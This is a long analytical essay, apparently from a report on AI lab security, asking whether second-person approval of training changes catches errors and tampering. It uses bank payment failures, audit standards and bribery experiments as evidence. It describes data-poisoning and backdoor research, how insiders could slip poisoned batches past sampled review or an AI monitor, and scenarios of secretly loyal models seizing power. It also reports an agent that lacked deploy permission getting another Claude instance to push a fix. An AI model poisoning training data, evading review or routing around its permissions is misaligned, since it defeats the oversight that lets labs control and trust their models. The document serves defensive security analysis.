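A checker decides whether one payment should go out, while an auditor later reviews a sample of past payments, or the whole log, to judge whether the checks work. The auditor can't stop those payments, but can notice patterns that individual checkers don't see, such as a checker who has approved 3,000 payments and never rejected one. Auditors also usually report to someone other than the managers who want the payments to go out.

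A bank needs audits as well as checkers because it may not otherwise find out that its checkers have stopped reading what they approve. Audits can't replace checkers, since an auditor can only report a loss after the money has gone.

### Three approvals for Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans to the cosmetics company Revlon, most of which weren't due for another three years. The bank was supposed to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Instead, it sent them about $900 million (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

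According to the 2021 ruling by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who heard the case, the bank's loan software, Flexcube, couldn't pay only the interest in this kind of restructuring. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everything, then direct the principal (the sum Revlon had borrowed) to an internal account so that it never left the bank. This required filling in three fields, but the first employee filled in only the one labelled "principal".

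Two more people then approved the transaction. Both believed, like the first, that the "principal" field was enough. The screen showed the internal account beside "principal", as they expected. The last approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account.

The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The warning would also have been true of the correct transaction, because the interest was supposed to leave, so even someone who read it carefully would have had no reason to stop.

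The approvers did more than rubber-stamp the payment. They knew the main danger, looked for the safeguard against it and thought they had found it. They were wrong about how the software worked, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. This is the same problem of shared errors that appears in the arithmetic of double-checking medicines. The software's instructions listed all three fields, so a checker who had started from the instructions instead of the screen might have caught the mistake.

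The first employee discovered the error the next day while reviewing the previous day's transactions. Even then, Citibank's staff initially suspected a software fault.

Lenders kept about $500 million of the money, and Furman ruled that they could. His decision was overturned, and in December 2022 Citibank settled with all ten of the lenders still in dispute, according to Law360's page on *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. That was more than two years after three people had approved the payment in an afternoon.

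### $81 trillion instead of $280

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a much larger but less costly mistake in April 2024, when it credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times, a payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

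Unlike the error in the Revlon payment, this one could be spotted without knowing the software's quirks. As Lake points out, $81 trillion is more than one and a half times the combined market value of the companies in the S&P 500. An official who had compared the amount with the instruction would have refused to approve it. The official therefore either didn't read the amount or had a screen that didn't show it clearly. Fortune doesn't describe the screen, so it's hard to tell which happened, but the first would be a clear case of rubber-stamping.

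Citigroup told Fortune that a payment of this size could never have gone through, that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving, and that its checks on the accounts promptly found the error. This is a reasonable defence of the bank's controls as a whole, but it does little to defend the second approval, which contributed nothing here. Later safeguards may even have made the approval worse, if the official took less care knowing that something else would catch a mistake. Nurses in the medicine trials seem to have done this when a colleague was going to check after them.

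### 711 warnings in one box

No second person had to approve the order behind the most expensive recent typing error at Citigroup's London trading business. The software showed warnings to the trader who placed the order, who then had to confirm it, and other teams monitored for problems afterwards. The case is still useful because the two British regulators that fined the firm published an almost minute-by-minute account of what the trader saw.

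On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the size of the order in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

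A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader could either cancel the whole order or override every warning that the software let traders override, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that one warning concerned the total value of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, said only that the software couldn't find the total.

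Some of the limits were "hard blocks", which a trader can't override, and these removed $248 billion from the order. The trader confirmed the remaining $196 billion by clicking "OK" in a final box.

The first box clearly had too many warnings, but the last one contained a single total, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Fewer warnings might therefore not have been enough. By that point the trader had just dismissed hundreds of messages and believed they had already checked the size, so another box probably looked like a routine step in placing an order.

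An earlier incident on the same desk suggests that traders had learned to ignore these boxes. In November 2020, a trader closed a correct warning about limits on the price of an order. The trader explained that the message came up often because of problems with market data and prices. The firm suffered only a minor loss.

### The people who were watching

The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. Within six seconds, the covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it didn't escalate any of them. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why.

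A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 notices about suspended orders. The team sent an email about the remaining eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader missed the error because there were too many warnings, and the risk team missed most of it because its software showed too few. A laboratory that cuts down the automatic flags on its request pages to avoid overwhelming reviewers could also remove warnings they need.

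The trader found the error more or less by accident. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader opened a different system, which showed the desk's overall position, to check that a junior colleague had booked another part of the deal correctly. The trader expected holdings of about $1.1 billion, but the system showed minus $800 million, and the negative figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and cancelled it after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at a loss of $48 million.

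### What the auditors already knew

Citigroup's internal auditors had found part of the problem 21 months earlier. In August 2020 they reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe had good reasons to override warnings, including those in the software that the trader later used. They warned that mistaken orders might go through and disrupt the market. The firm's compliance staff raised a similar concern that October.

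The main advantage of an audit is that it can find problems like this, which no one placing or approving a single order could have discovered. But the auditors couldn't fix it themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledges that the firm corrected a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff identified during those four years, yet traders could still click through the box in May 2022.

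The same notice describes an approval rule that failed because traders didn't know about it. Changes to the limits in one of the firm's price-quoting systems needed a committee's approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to one limit without that approval, including 31 increases. A review of the committee's decisions would not have found the problem, since the changes never reached the committee.

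The Financial Conduct Authority concludes that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the entire order that led to the share sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but London had none until the firm added one 11 days afterwards. The regulator also notes that a block like this offers some protection against deliberate abuse, since it stops any order above the limit whatever the trader's reasons.

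The fines came to about £62 million. A laboratory could set hard limits of its own, such as one on how many times a run may repeat a batch. But these limits are much harder to choose for training, because a harmful batch of 20,000 examples may be the same size as a useful one, whereas a $444 billion order is wrong at any bank.

### The right number in the wrong unit

In April 2018, the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities meant to pay employees who owned its shares a dividend of 1,000 won per share, but an employee entered 1,000 shares per share instead. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Ordered to Compensate for "Ghost Stock" Dividend Error* reports that the firm credited about 2.81 billion shares, worth 112 trillion won. For each share they owned, employees received new shares worth almost 40 million won instead of 1,000 won.

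The Financial Services Commission's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018), the regulator's account of its reforms, doesn't mention whether a second person approved the entry. If someone did, they could easily have missed the error, because the number, 1,000, was correct and only the unit was wrong. A reviewer can check every digit on a form against the instruction and still miss an error in what the digits refer to. The equivalent in AI training might be scoring code that gives a reward of the right size for the wrong outcome.

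As its main remedy, the commission required brokerages to pay cash dividends through the banks' payment system and keep a separate system for share dividends, so that the two could not be confused. It also ordered caps on how many shares anyone could move at once by hand, and a daily comparison of a firm's total holdings of a share with the sum of its customers' holdings.

Samsung Securities also took 37 minutes to halt trading in the mistaken shares after it learned of the error, and some employees sold shares in that time. The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses* reports that the share price fell by up to 11.7% that day. The commission told brokerages to install an emergency button.

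Almost eight years later, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made nearly the same mistake. In February 2026 it credited people in a promotion with 2,000 bitcoin each instead of 2,000 won (Financial News, 2026). The credits totaled about 620,000 bitcoin, roughly 15 times what the exchange held. Bithumb had a rule that several people must approve a payment, but its chief executive told parliament that the company had left this step out while upgrading its systems, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

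A second approver at Bithumb might also have missed the error by checking only for the number 2,000, which was there. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), from South Korea's Financial Services Commission, requires a cross-check by a third party and more approvals for larger payments. It also requires software that blocks any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

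### Totals that don't add up

Employees caught all three Citigroup errors by looking at what the bank had done, not by rechecking the original form. One found the $81 trillion credit while looking at account balances, the London trader was looking at the desk's overall position, and another employee found the Revlon payment while looking at the previous day's transactions. The approval screens showed what someone had asked the bank to do.

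A laboratory could copy part of this by checking whether the fingerprints of the files a run read match those of the approved files.

That comparison wouldn't reveal whether an approved file was harmful. Banks have an advantage over laboratories here because their accounts must balance. A bank must take from one account whatever it adds to another, so a large error produces a discrepancy that someone can notice without knowing its cause. Training has no equivalent check. If 625 of the examples in the spreadsheet batch are poisoned, the file still contains 20,000 examples, the run still finishes, and the scores for spreadsheet questions may still go up.

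### What a signature proves

Accountants have long argued about how to tell whether someone really carried out a review. Auditors of American public companies often have to judge internal controls as well as accounts, and many of those controls consist of a manager checking figures and signing them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their audits, addressed the matter in October 2013 in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11*. The alert followed a significant number of deficiencies in audits of internal control over the previous three years, according to Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* (2013).

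The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2014) raises the question of how to test reviews by management. The PCAOB holds that a signature by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. A signature shows that a manager had the document and was willing to sign it, but not whether they checked every figure or none.

The alert directs auditors to find out what the manager compared the figures with, how large a difference would have prompted questions, and what the manager did about differences of that size. They should also consider whether the manager had the competence and authority to challenge the figures, and whether the figures were accurate. To answer these questions, an auditor can interview the manager, read the notes and emails from the review, watch a review or repeat it independently.

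If an auditor had asked the three people who approved the Revlon payment what they were checking, they would have given a good answer, that they were making sure the principal stayed in the bank. The auditor would have found the flaw only by asking how they knew it would, or by repeating the check against the software's instructions.

An auditor applying the same standard to the spreadsheet batch would want to know which examples the approver opened, who chose them, and what would have made the approver refuse. A record with only "Approved" and a timestamp would include none of this. The approver could record most of it in a short note, such as "opened 40 at random, two had wrong formulas, author removed the faulty template", which an auditor could later check against the file.

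Writing such a note takes a few minutes, longer than the 90 seconds available for each change in the earlier example of an overloaded laboratory. A hurried approver can also copy yesterday's note. The problem has persisted, too. Three years after the alert, the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) still advised auditors to pay particular attention to controls that contain a review.

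### Errors that never make the news

We can't tell from these cases how often two-person approval fails. When a checker notices an extra zero and sends the payment back, the maker corrects it and nobody outside the department hears about it. The errors that reach courts, regulators and newspapers are the ones that got past the checker, so the public cases would look much the same whether checkers caught nearly all errors or hardly any.

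Figures on near misses have the same limitation. Lake reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, counting payments that the bank processed for the wrong amount and then recovered. The figures became public because the Financial Times saw an internal report. Ten near misses could mean that checkers stopped 990 out of 1,000 such errors, or only one out of 11. The fall from 13 to ten isn't good evidence of improvement either, since numbers this small can easily change by chance.

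The public record also over-represents enormous errors, because they are hard to overlook for long. If Citigroup had credited the customer with $820 instead of $280, a third employee would have had no strange balance to notice, and the error might have lasted until the customer or an auditor found it. Most faulty training changes are probably more like the $820 error than the $81 trillion one.

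## Does evidence from honest mistakes apply to deliberate tampering?

Nearly all the research on double checks concerns people who make honest mistakes and want a colleague to notice, such as a nurse who draws up the wrong dose or a bank employee who fills in the wrong field. An insider who tampers with a training change instead hopes the approver will miss it, and can plan around the approver's habits.

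### Faults that someone has hidden

Accidental faults occur regardless of how busy or careful the approver is, but an insider may be able to choose when to submit a harmful change and who reviews it. Suppose a laboratory's approvers do half their reviews carefully, missing 10% of faults, and half in a hurry, missing 50%. If accidental faults fall evenly across both, approvers miss 30% of them, and a laboratory that measured its miss rate with planted faults would also get 30%. But an insider who can tell when approvers are in a hurry can submit the change then, when the miss rate is 50%. The gap could be wider if authors choose their own approvers and some approvers are much less thorough than others, as seems true of the Utah judges.

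Honest mistakes also tend to leave clues. In the code review experiment, a reviewer could find the missing equals sign by reading the documentation above it. A nurse can compare a dose with a prescription somebody else wrote. But the author of a training change often supplies the data, the explanation and the test results, so an insider can make all three agree.

Evidence that a check fails applies to tampering better than evidence that it works. If approvers miss a third of the faults that nobody tried to hide, they'll probably miss at least a third of the hidden ones. (There are exceptions, such as a training example that urges violence on behalf of a politician, which is easier to recognise than a missing equals sign.) But if approvers catch 95% of accidents, they could still catch almost no tampering.

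### One hundred random items

Random sampling removes some of the insider's advantage, because nobody can predict which items the approver will open. If a share p of the items is faulty and the approver opens n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 8% of items are faulty, as in the larger leak of reasoning at Anthropic, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to about 1% if only 0.01% of items are faulty.

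| Share of items with the fault | Chance that 100 random items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

At a minute each, the 29,956 items in the bottom row would take one person about 12 working weeks.

Accidents can be this rare too, as the smaller leak in Claude Opus 4.6 was. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concedes that an inspector would have had more trouble finding that leak, and suggests aiming some inspections at the most influential parts of training. Still, only some accidents are this rare, while an insider has a reason to use as few examples as will work.

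The table also assumes that the approver recognises every faulty item they open. A random sample of 100 examples will almost always include a poisoned one, even at the lowest poisoned share in the Qwen experiments. But if the approver recognises only one poisoned example in ten, the chance of noticing any in that sample is 27%.

Recognition was far from perfect in those experiments, even though the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes an AI monitor that read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning they were. At the lowest share of poisoned data, a sample of that size would contain about three poisoned conversations on average. The monitor gave its top rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. That would have been enough to start an investigation, but the paper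 warns that a more sophisticated attacker might write data that such a monitor can't distinguish from harmless data.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

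Researchers pretrained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

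For the largest models, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all the documents were the same length, a random sample of 100 would include a poisoned one about once in 6,000 tries. A reviewer would have to open nearly 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a second approver at a laboratory would review. They trained Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so the results on a request page would have looked fine.

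This pattern makes large batches much harder to check. Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned examples. If they are mixed with 1,000 clean ones, they make up 9% of the batch, and a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If they are mixed with 100,000 clean ones, they make up 0.1%, and a sample of the same size will include none of them nine times out of ten. Banerjee and Aarne also conclude that sampling and manual inspection get less useful as datasets grow.

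Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and they didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

More complicated behaviour also seems to take much more data. In the Qwen experiments, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act on it, and still appeared in only about 70% of the situations meant to activate it. An insider who wants a secret loyalty may therefore have to get far more data past the approvers than one who wants a simple backdoor. Approvers who check a random sample would then be more likely to catch the tampering, at least if the insider uses published methods.

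### Two officials and one bribe

An insider who can't deceive the approver might try to recruit them. Governments and anti-corruption organisations often recommend four-eyes control because they assume two people are harder to bribe than one. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory games.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) had 192 people in Munich play ten rounds of such a game for money. One player could send a bribe to an official, who could accept it and then do the briber a favour. Each favour cost outsiders more than the briber and the official together gained. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, a medical charity. The neutrally worded instructions never mentioned bribery.

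Some officials decided alone, while others decided in pairs and had to agree before a corrupt deal could go through. If a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect.

Officials working alone completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. Pairs completed 47% of deals when each member received a full bribe and 42% when they had to split one. If each member had decided independently at the solo rate, pairs would have completed only about 6%.

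The veto did little good because honest officials often gave in. When the two initially disagreed about doing the favour, the deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Only about 12% of the statements they sent each other mentioned the harm to outsiders. When one did, someone usually went on to argue for keeping the briber happy so that more money would come. Pairs were also shrewder than individuals, tending to refuse small bribes and reward large ones.

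In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. They also found that groups were more corrupt, both when offering bribes and when taking them.

A third experiment, reported in *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), had a different result. Requiring two people to agree before they could offer a bribe made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

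Communication may explain the disagreement. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, notes that group members could talk to each other in the two experiments where four-eyes control failed, but not in the one where it helped. Horten tested the idea with 177 people, mostly students, in a game where a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Each official accepted about half the bribes, whether or not they could talk. Without communication, both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. After a 30-second text chat, both accepted 41% of the time, but they also agreed to refuse more often.

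Talking helped the two officials reach the same answer, but apparently didn't make anyone greedier. The evidence is weak, since this was a student's seminar paper and the players earned snacks instead of money. But the result fits the experience in hospitals, where a second check adds little when the second nurse hears the first one's answer.

### What the games leave out

*Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) argues from such experiments that four-eyes control doesn't reduce corruption. Two people who work together develop sympathy for each other, so one overlooks the other's offence and then becomes entangled in it. Each can also use the other's agreement as an excuse. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's later result suggests that Lambsdorff's conclusion is too broad, but entanglement is a plausible danger for laboratories because an approver who signed a bad change without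 reading it has a reason to hope that nobody investigates.

The largest difference between these games and an AI lab is that the second official received money from the bribe, while most approvers would gain nothing from an insider's tampering unless the insider offered them something. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found that working together encourages dishonesty, particularly when both partners stand to profit equally. An approver on the insider's team, whose bonus depends on the same launch, may therefore be easier to win over than one from another team.

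The stakes were also tiny. Schickora's participants earned about €14 on average, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. The games show how easily a willing person can persuade a hesitant one when both will profit, but we can't infer from them how many engineers would help a colleague sabotage a model.

### Deceive or recruit

Lambsdorff accepts that requiring a second key or signature makes it harder for one person to do damage alone, which is why he thinks the rule suits nuclear weapons and large bank transfers. At a laboratory, the rule means an insider must deceive or recruit the second approver.

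Recruiting an accomplice is dangerous for an insider because the colleague they approach may report them. If one colleague in five would do so, an insider who needs one accomplice has a 20% chance of exposure before submitting anything. If the approver signs off without reading, the insider avoids this risk because they don't need an accomplice. But they still have to write a false explanation of the change, which is harder to pass off later as an honest mistake than a bad file with no explanation.

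The request also leaves a record that investigators can use later. Souly and colleagues note that attackers have to choose their poisoned examples first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model and adapt to what they find. Forethought suggests that companies save all their training data so that auditors can use it when they examine the finished model. A better detection tool might catch a bad batch months after a hurried approver let it through, provided the laboratory has kept the file and the insider can't alter the log.

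The chance that a colleague will find tampering might deter an insider from trying it. Studies of accidents can't measure this benefit, because a nurse doesn't choose whether to make a mistake.

### How much detection is enough?

In the standard account, which Schickora traces to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. Suppose tampering brings the insider a gain G if it succeeds and a penalty P if the laboratory detects it, and the chance of detection is d. The insider's average return is then (1 − d)G − dP, which is a loss when d is greater than G/(G + P).

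If the penalty is nine times the gain, a check that detects just over 10% of tampering could be enough to deter it. If the penalty only equals the gain, the laboratory needs to detect more than half. If approvers rely on a random sample with a 1% chance of including the fault, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain.

An insider who needs to make several separate changes would give the laboratory several chances to detect the tampering. If each change independently has a 10% chance of detection, the laboratory has a 41% chance of detecting at least one of five. But it may find a fault without being able to show that someone planted it. If the laboratory finds 20% of tampered changes but treats half of those as accidents, the chance of punishment for each change is only 10%.

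People may also fear detection more than the formula implies. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) ran a bribery game in which corrupt pairs faced a small risk of exclusion from the experiment without pay. Horten gives the risk as 0.3% in the published version, so the penalty would have to be over 332 times the gain to make bribery unprofitable on average. Participants could lose only their earnings from the experiment. The threat still significantly reduced corruption, even though participants typically underestimated the chance of discovery. This is encouraging for imperfect checks, at least where insiders don't already know that nobody reads the requests.

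### People who expect to escape punishment

Deterrence works much less well against someone who expects to gain power over the people who would punish them, partly because they may value that power more than the money and freedom a court can take away. If they value it at nine times the worst available punishment, the detection rate has to exceed 90% to deter them.

The formula also assumes that detection leads to punishment, however late it comes. But if secretly loyal models have already seized power, as Forethought fears they might, an investigator who finds the poisoned batch may have nobody to report it to. For this kind of insider, d therefore includes only detection that comes early enough to stop the plan, and a permanent record loses much of its value.

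Forethought's author thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic in this way once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Until then, the usual penalties probably cover most of what an insider could gain, such as a payment from a foreign government or a model that favours a friend's company. (A foreign agent who can leave the country before anyone finds the fault is an exception.)

An engineer who helps a would-be ruler by approving the batch risks the same prison sentence, but is promised only a share of the power and can't enforce the promise. A modest chance of detection might therefore deter the engineer even if it wouldn't deter the leader. But Schickora's pairs were only slightly less corrupt when they had to split the bribe, so a smaller share may not deter accomplices much. If AI systems eventually do the technical work, the second approver may be the only other person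 whose help or inattention the leader still needs.

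## Which training changes should need a second human approval?

A laboratory that can't read every training change carefully has to choose which ones a second person should read. Some security specialists want several people to approve every sensitive change. Others would drop most approvals because people stop paying attention to them, and would instead hold someone responsible for the outcome. A third option is to keep human approval for the few changes that could do the most harm and let software check the rest.

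### Two keys for everything

In July 2023 Anthropic argued for two-party control, which stops anyone from acting alone on a critical system. It compared this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and pointed to similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models, and thought even small AI companies could manage this.

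In Anthropic's design, employees have no permanent access to critical systems. Someone who needs access gives a coworker a business reason, and the coworker approves it for a limited time. This makes theft harder, but it does much less to prevent tampering. A coworker who approves an engineer's access to the training system for an afternoon has agreed that the engineer has a reason to be there, but hasn't seen the 20,000 examples the engineer is about to upload.

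Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise every change to a dataset and to the software that filters training data. If the filter weren't covered, an insider who couldn't get a poisoned file past it could replace it with a worse one. They also want several people to authorise each release, and someone to verify independently that the model being deployed is the one that was authorised.

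They concede that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them, and call for research into less disruptive versions. In the earlier example of 400 changes a day, reviewing each change once for 15 minutes takes 100 hours, and a second approver would double that. If a laboratory adopts the rule without providing the extra hours, its reviewers will probably spend only 90 seconds on each approval.

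### Responsibility in place of approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in 2026 that companies are wrong to treat human approval as the gold standard. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports him saying that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He blames the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way to work. He gives the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

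Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record who it acted for. When an agent's script brings a service down, whoever deployed that agent is to blame, even if nobody approved the script. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a limit on what it may do. IBM has also called for human accountability throughout AI development, warning that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

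The experiments on attention largely support Brandwine's diagnosis, but his remedy suits outages better than training. People notice an outage quickly and can use the logs to find who caused it. A poisoned batch of training data may have no visible effect for months, and investigators may never trace a slight increase in a model's flattery to one change. Brandwine was also discussing the actions of AI agents, not engineers' changes to a model's training. Without a second approver, a junior insider could again act alone.

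### Human approval where it matters most

Anthropic takes the third approach with its own code, about 80% of which Claude now writes. Clinton says the company sorts its code by risk. Some codebases have strict rules on human approval. In others, AI agents can approve a change, and people later review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. The company logs the reasoning behind every approval.

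Clinton offers some evidence that automatic approval can work. The software company Intercom approves 19% of its code changes automatically, and its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other improvements at Intercom could explain those figures.

An incident at Anthropic shows why a company might still want human approval at some gates. One of Anthropic's agents investigates failures but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another copy of Claude, which could write code, to push a fix for it. Anthropic caught this in a human review. Clinton describes it as a lesson learned the hard way, which suggests that Anthropic had not anticipated this workaround. An automatic rule can easily miss a workaround that nobody anticipated.

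### What the rules cover now

The most relevant standard for two-person approval is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which companies can adopt to prevent tampering with the software they produce. Anthropic recommended it for AI in a 2023 proposal, arguing that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software.

At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, a line of development that the organisation has chosen to guard. Level 4 is the highest level for source code in version 1.2, which SLSA lists as current. The author can be one of the two people, but both must be human, so a change that an AI agent uploads would seem to need two human reviewers unless the organisation has given that agent a standing exception.

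Level 4 closes some loopholes that matter for training. The two people must approve the final version, so an author can't add a line after a colleague has agreed. Anthropic applied a similar principle when it made repaired environments pass certification again after its April freeze. Each approval also covers only one branch, so moving approved code from one protected branch to another requires a new review.

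SLSA covers source code, but the spreadsheet batch may sit in separate storage, so a laboratory could meet Level 4 by having two people approve only the line that points to the file. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security of the code, but two people who approve without reading can still satisfy the two-person rule.

The security measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are mainly meant to prevent theft of model weights. An employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, which expires automatically. Anthropic also requires additional reviews of some code changes in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. The two-person rule for weight access does not cover changes to training data or rewards.

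These measures also aren't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. It had covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The people who start training jobs are best placed to tamper with them, and many probably meet the new definition.

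The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, developers make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access can't cause a catastrophe, including by modifying a model without authorisation. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic has since revised the policy, most recently in July.

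The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, also concentrates on theft. Companies that sign it agree to encrypt unreleased weights, register every copy and limit who can reach them. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management. One measure deals directly with changes to training by requiring companies to check training data for signs of tampering or find another way to reduce the risk of sabotage. The code's list of security measures doesn't include a second person's approval.

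xAI's promise after the Grok incident, to prevent unreviewed changes to the chatbot's prompt, is closer to a rule about training changes than most of these, but a prompt isn't part of training.

### Forty changes out of 400

Suppose a laboratory has 400 training changes a day and ten hours of reviewers' time. If each review takes 15 minutes, people can review 40 of the changes. Three questions can help the laboratory choose which ones to review.

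Whether a change needs a second approval should depend partly on whether it will reach a released model, since many changes affect only experiments that the laboratory will throw away. Indirect routes count too, because an experimental model that writes training data for a model the public will use can pass on a hidden trait. An experimental file that later goes into a release run should also need a new approval, much as SLSA requires when code moves to another protected branch.

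A training change should need a second human approval if it alters a reward or data about the model's values. Such data might teach the model when to refuse a request, how to discuss politics or whether to accept correction. All rewards are included, even those for ordinary programming tasks, because Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments showed that these can also make a model dangerous.

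A change should be considered for a second approval if it is of a new kind. For example, the first batch that a new script generates deserves a closer look than the tenth. Changes to the data filters, the automatic checks or the rules for sorting changes also belong in this group, since one bad change to a filter could let hundreds of bad files through.

The numbers might come out like this:

| Type of change | Changes a day | Human reviews a day |
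|---|---|---|
| Alters a reward or data on values in a model meant for release | 24 | 24 |
| Other change to such a model, new in kind | 8 | 8 |
| Other change to such a model, familiar in kind | 88 | 6, at random |
| Affects only experiments | 280 | 2, at random |

The first version of the spreadsheet batch would fall in the second row. A later batch from the same script, with the same model writing the answers, would fall in the third.

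If the 32 changes in the top two rows contain half of the serious faults, and the third row contains the rest, the reviewers will open about 53% of the faulty changes. If they picked 40 of the 400 changes at random, they would open about 10%. Glancing at every change for 90 seconds would work better than the tiers only if a glance were more than about half as likely as a full review to catch a fault. These results depend on where the faults are, which a laboratory would have to learn from its own records.

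Tiers may also help reviewers stay alert. If four of the 400 changes have serious faults, 1% of the whole queue is faulty, but about 5% of the changes that reach a reviewer are. The research on rare targets suggests that people miss fewer faults when faults are more common. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than single permission prompts, which is weak evidence that people pay more attention to a few substantial requests. (The Italian neonatal units that checked selectively reported more errors, but differences in reporting probably explain that.)

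Fifteen minutes will still be too short for some changes. If reviewing a new reward for honesty takes two hours, it takes as long as eight ordinary reviews. A laboratory might reasonably accept that, as long as it can use the tiers to decide which eight to give up.

### The other 360

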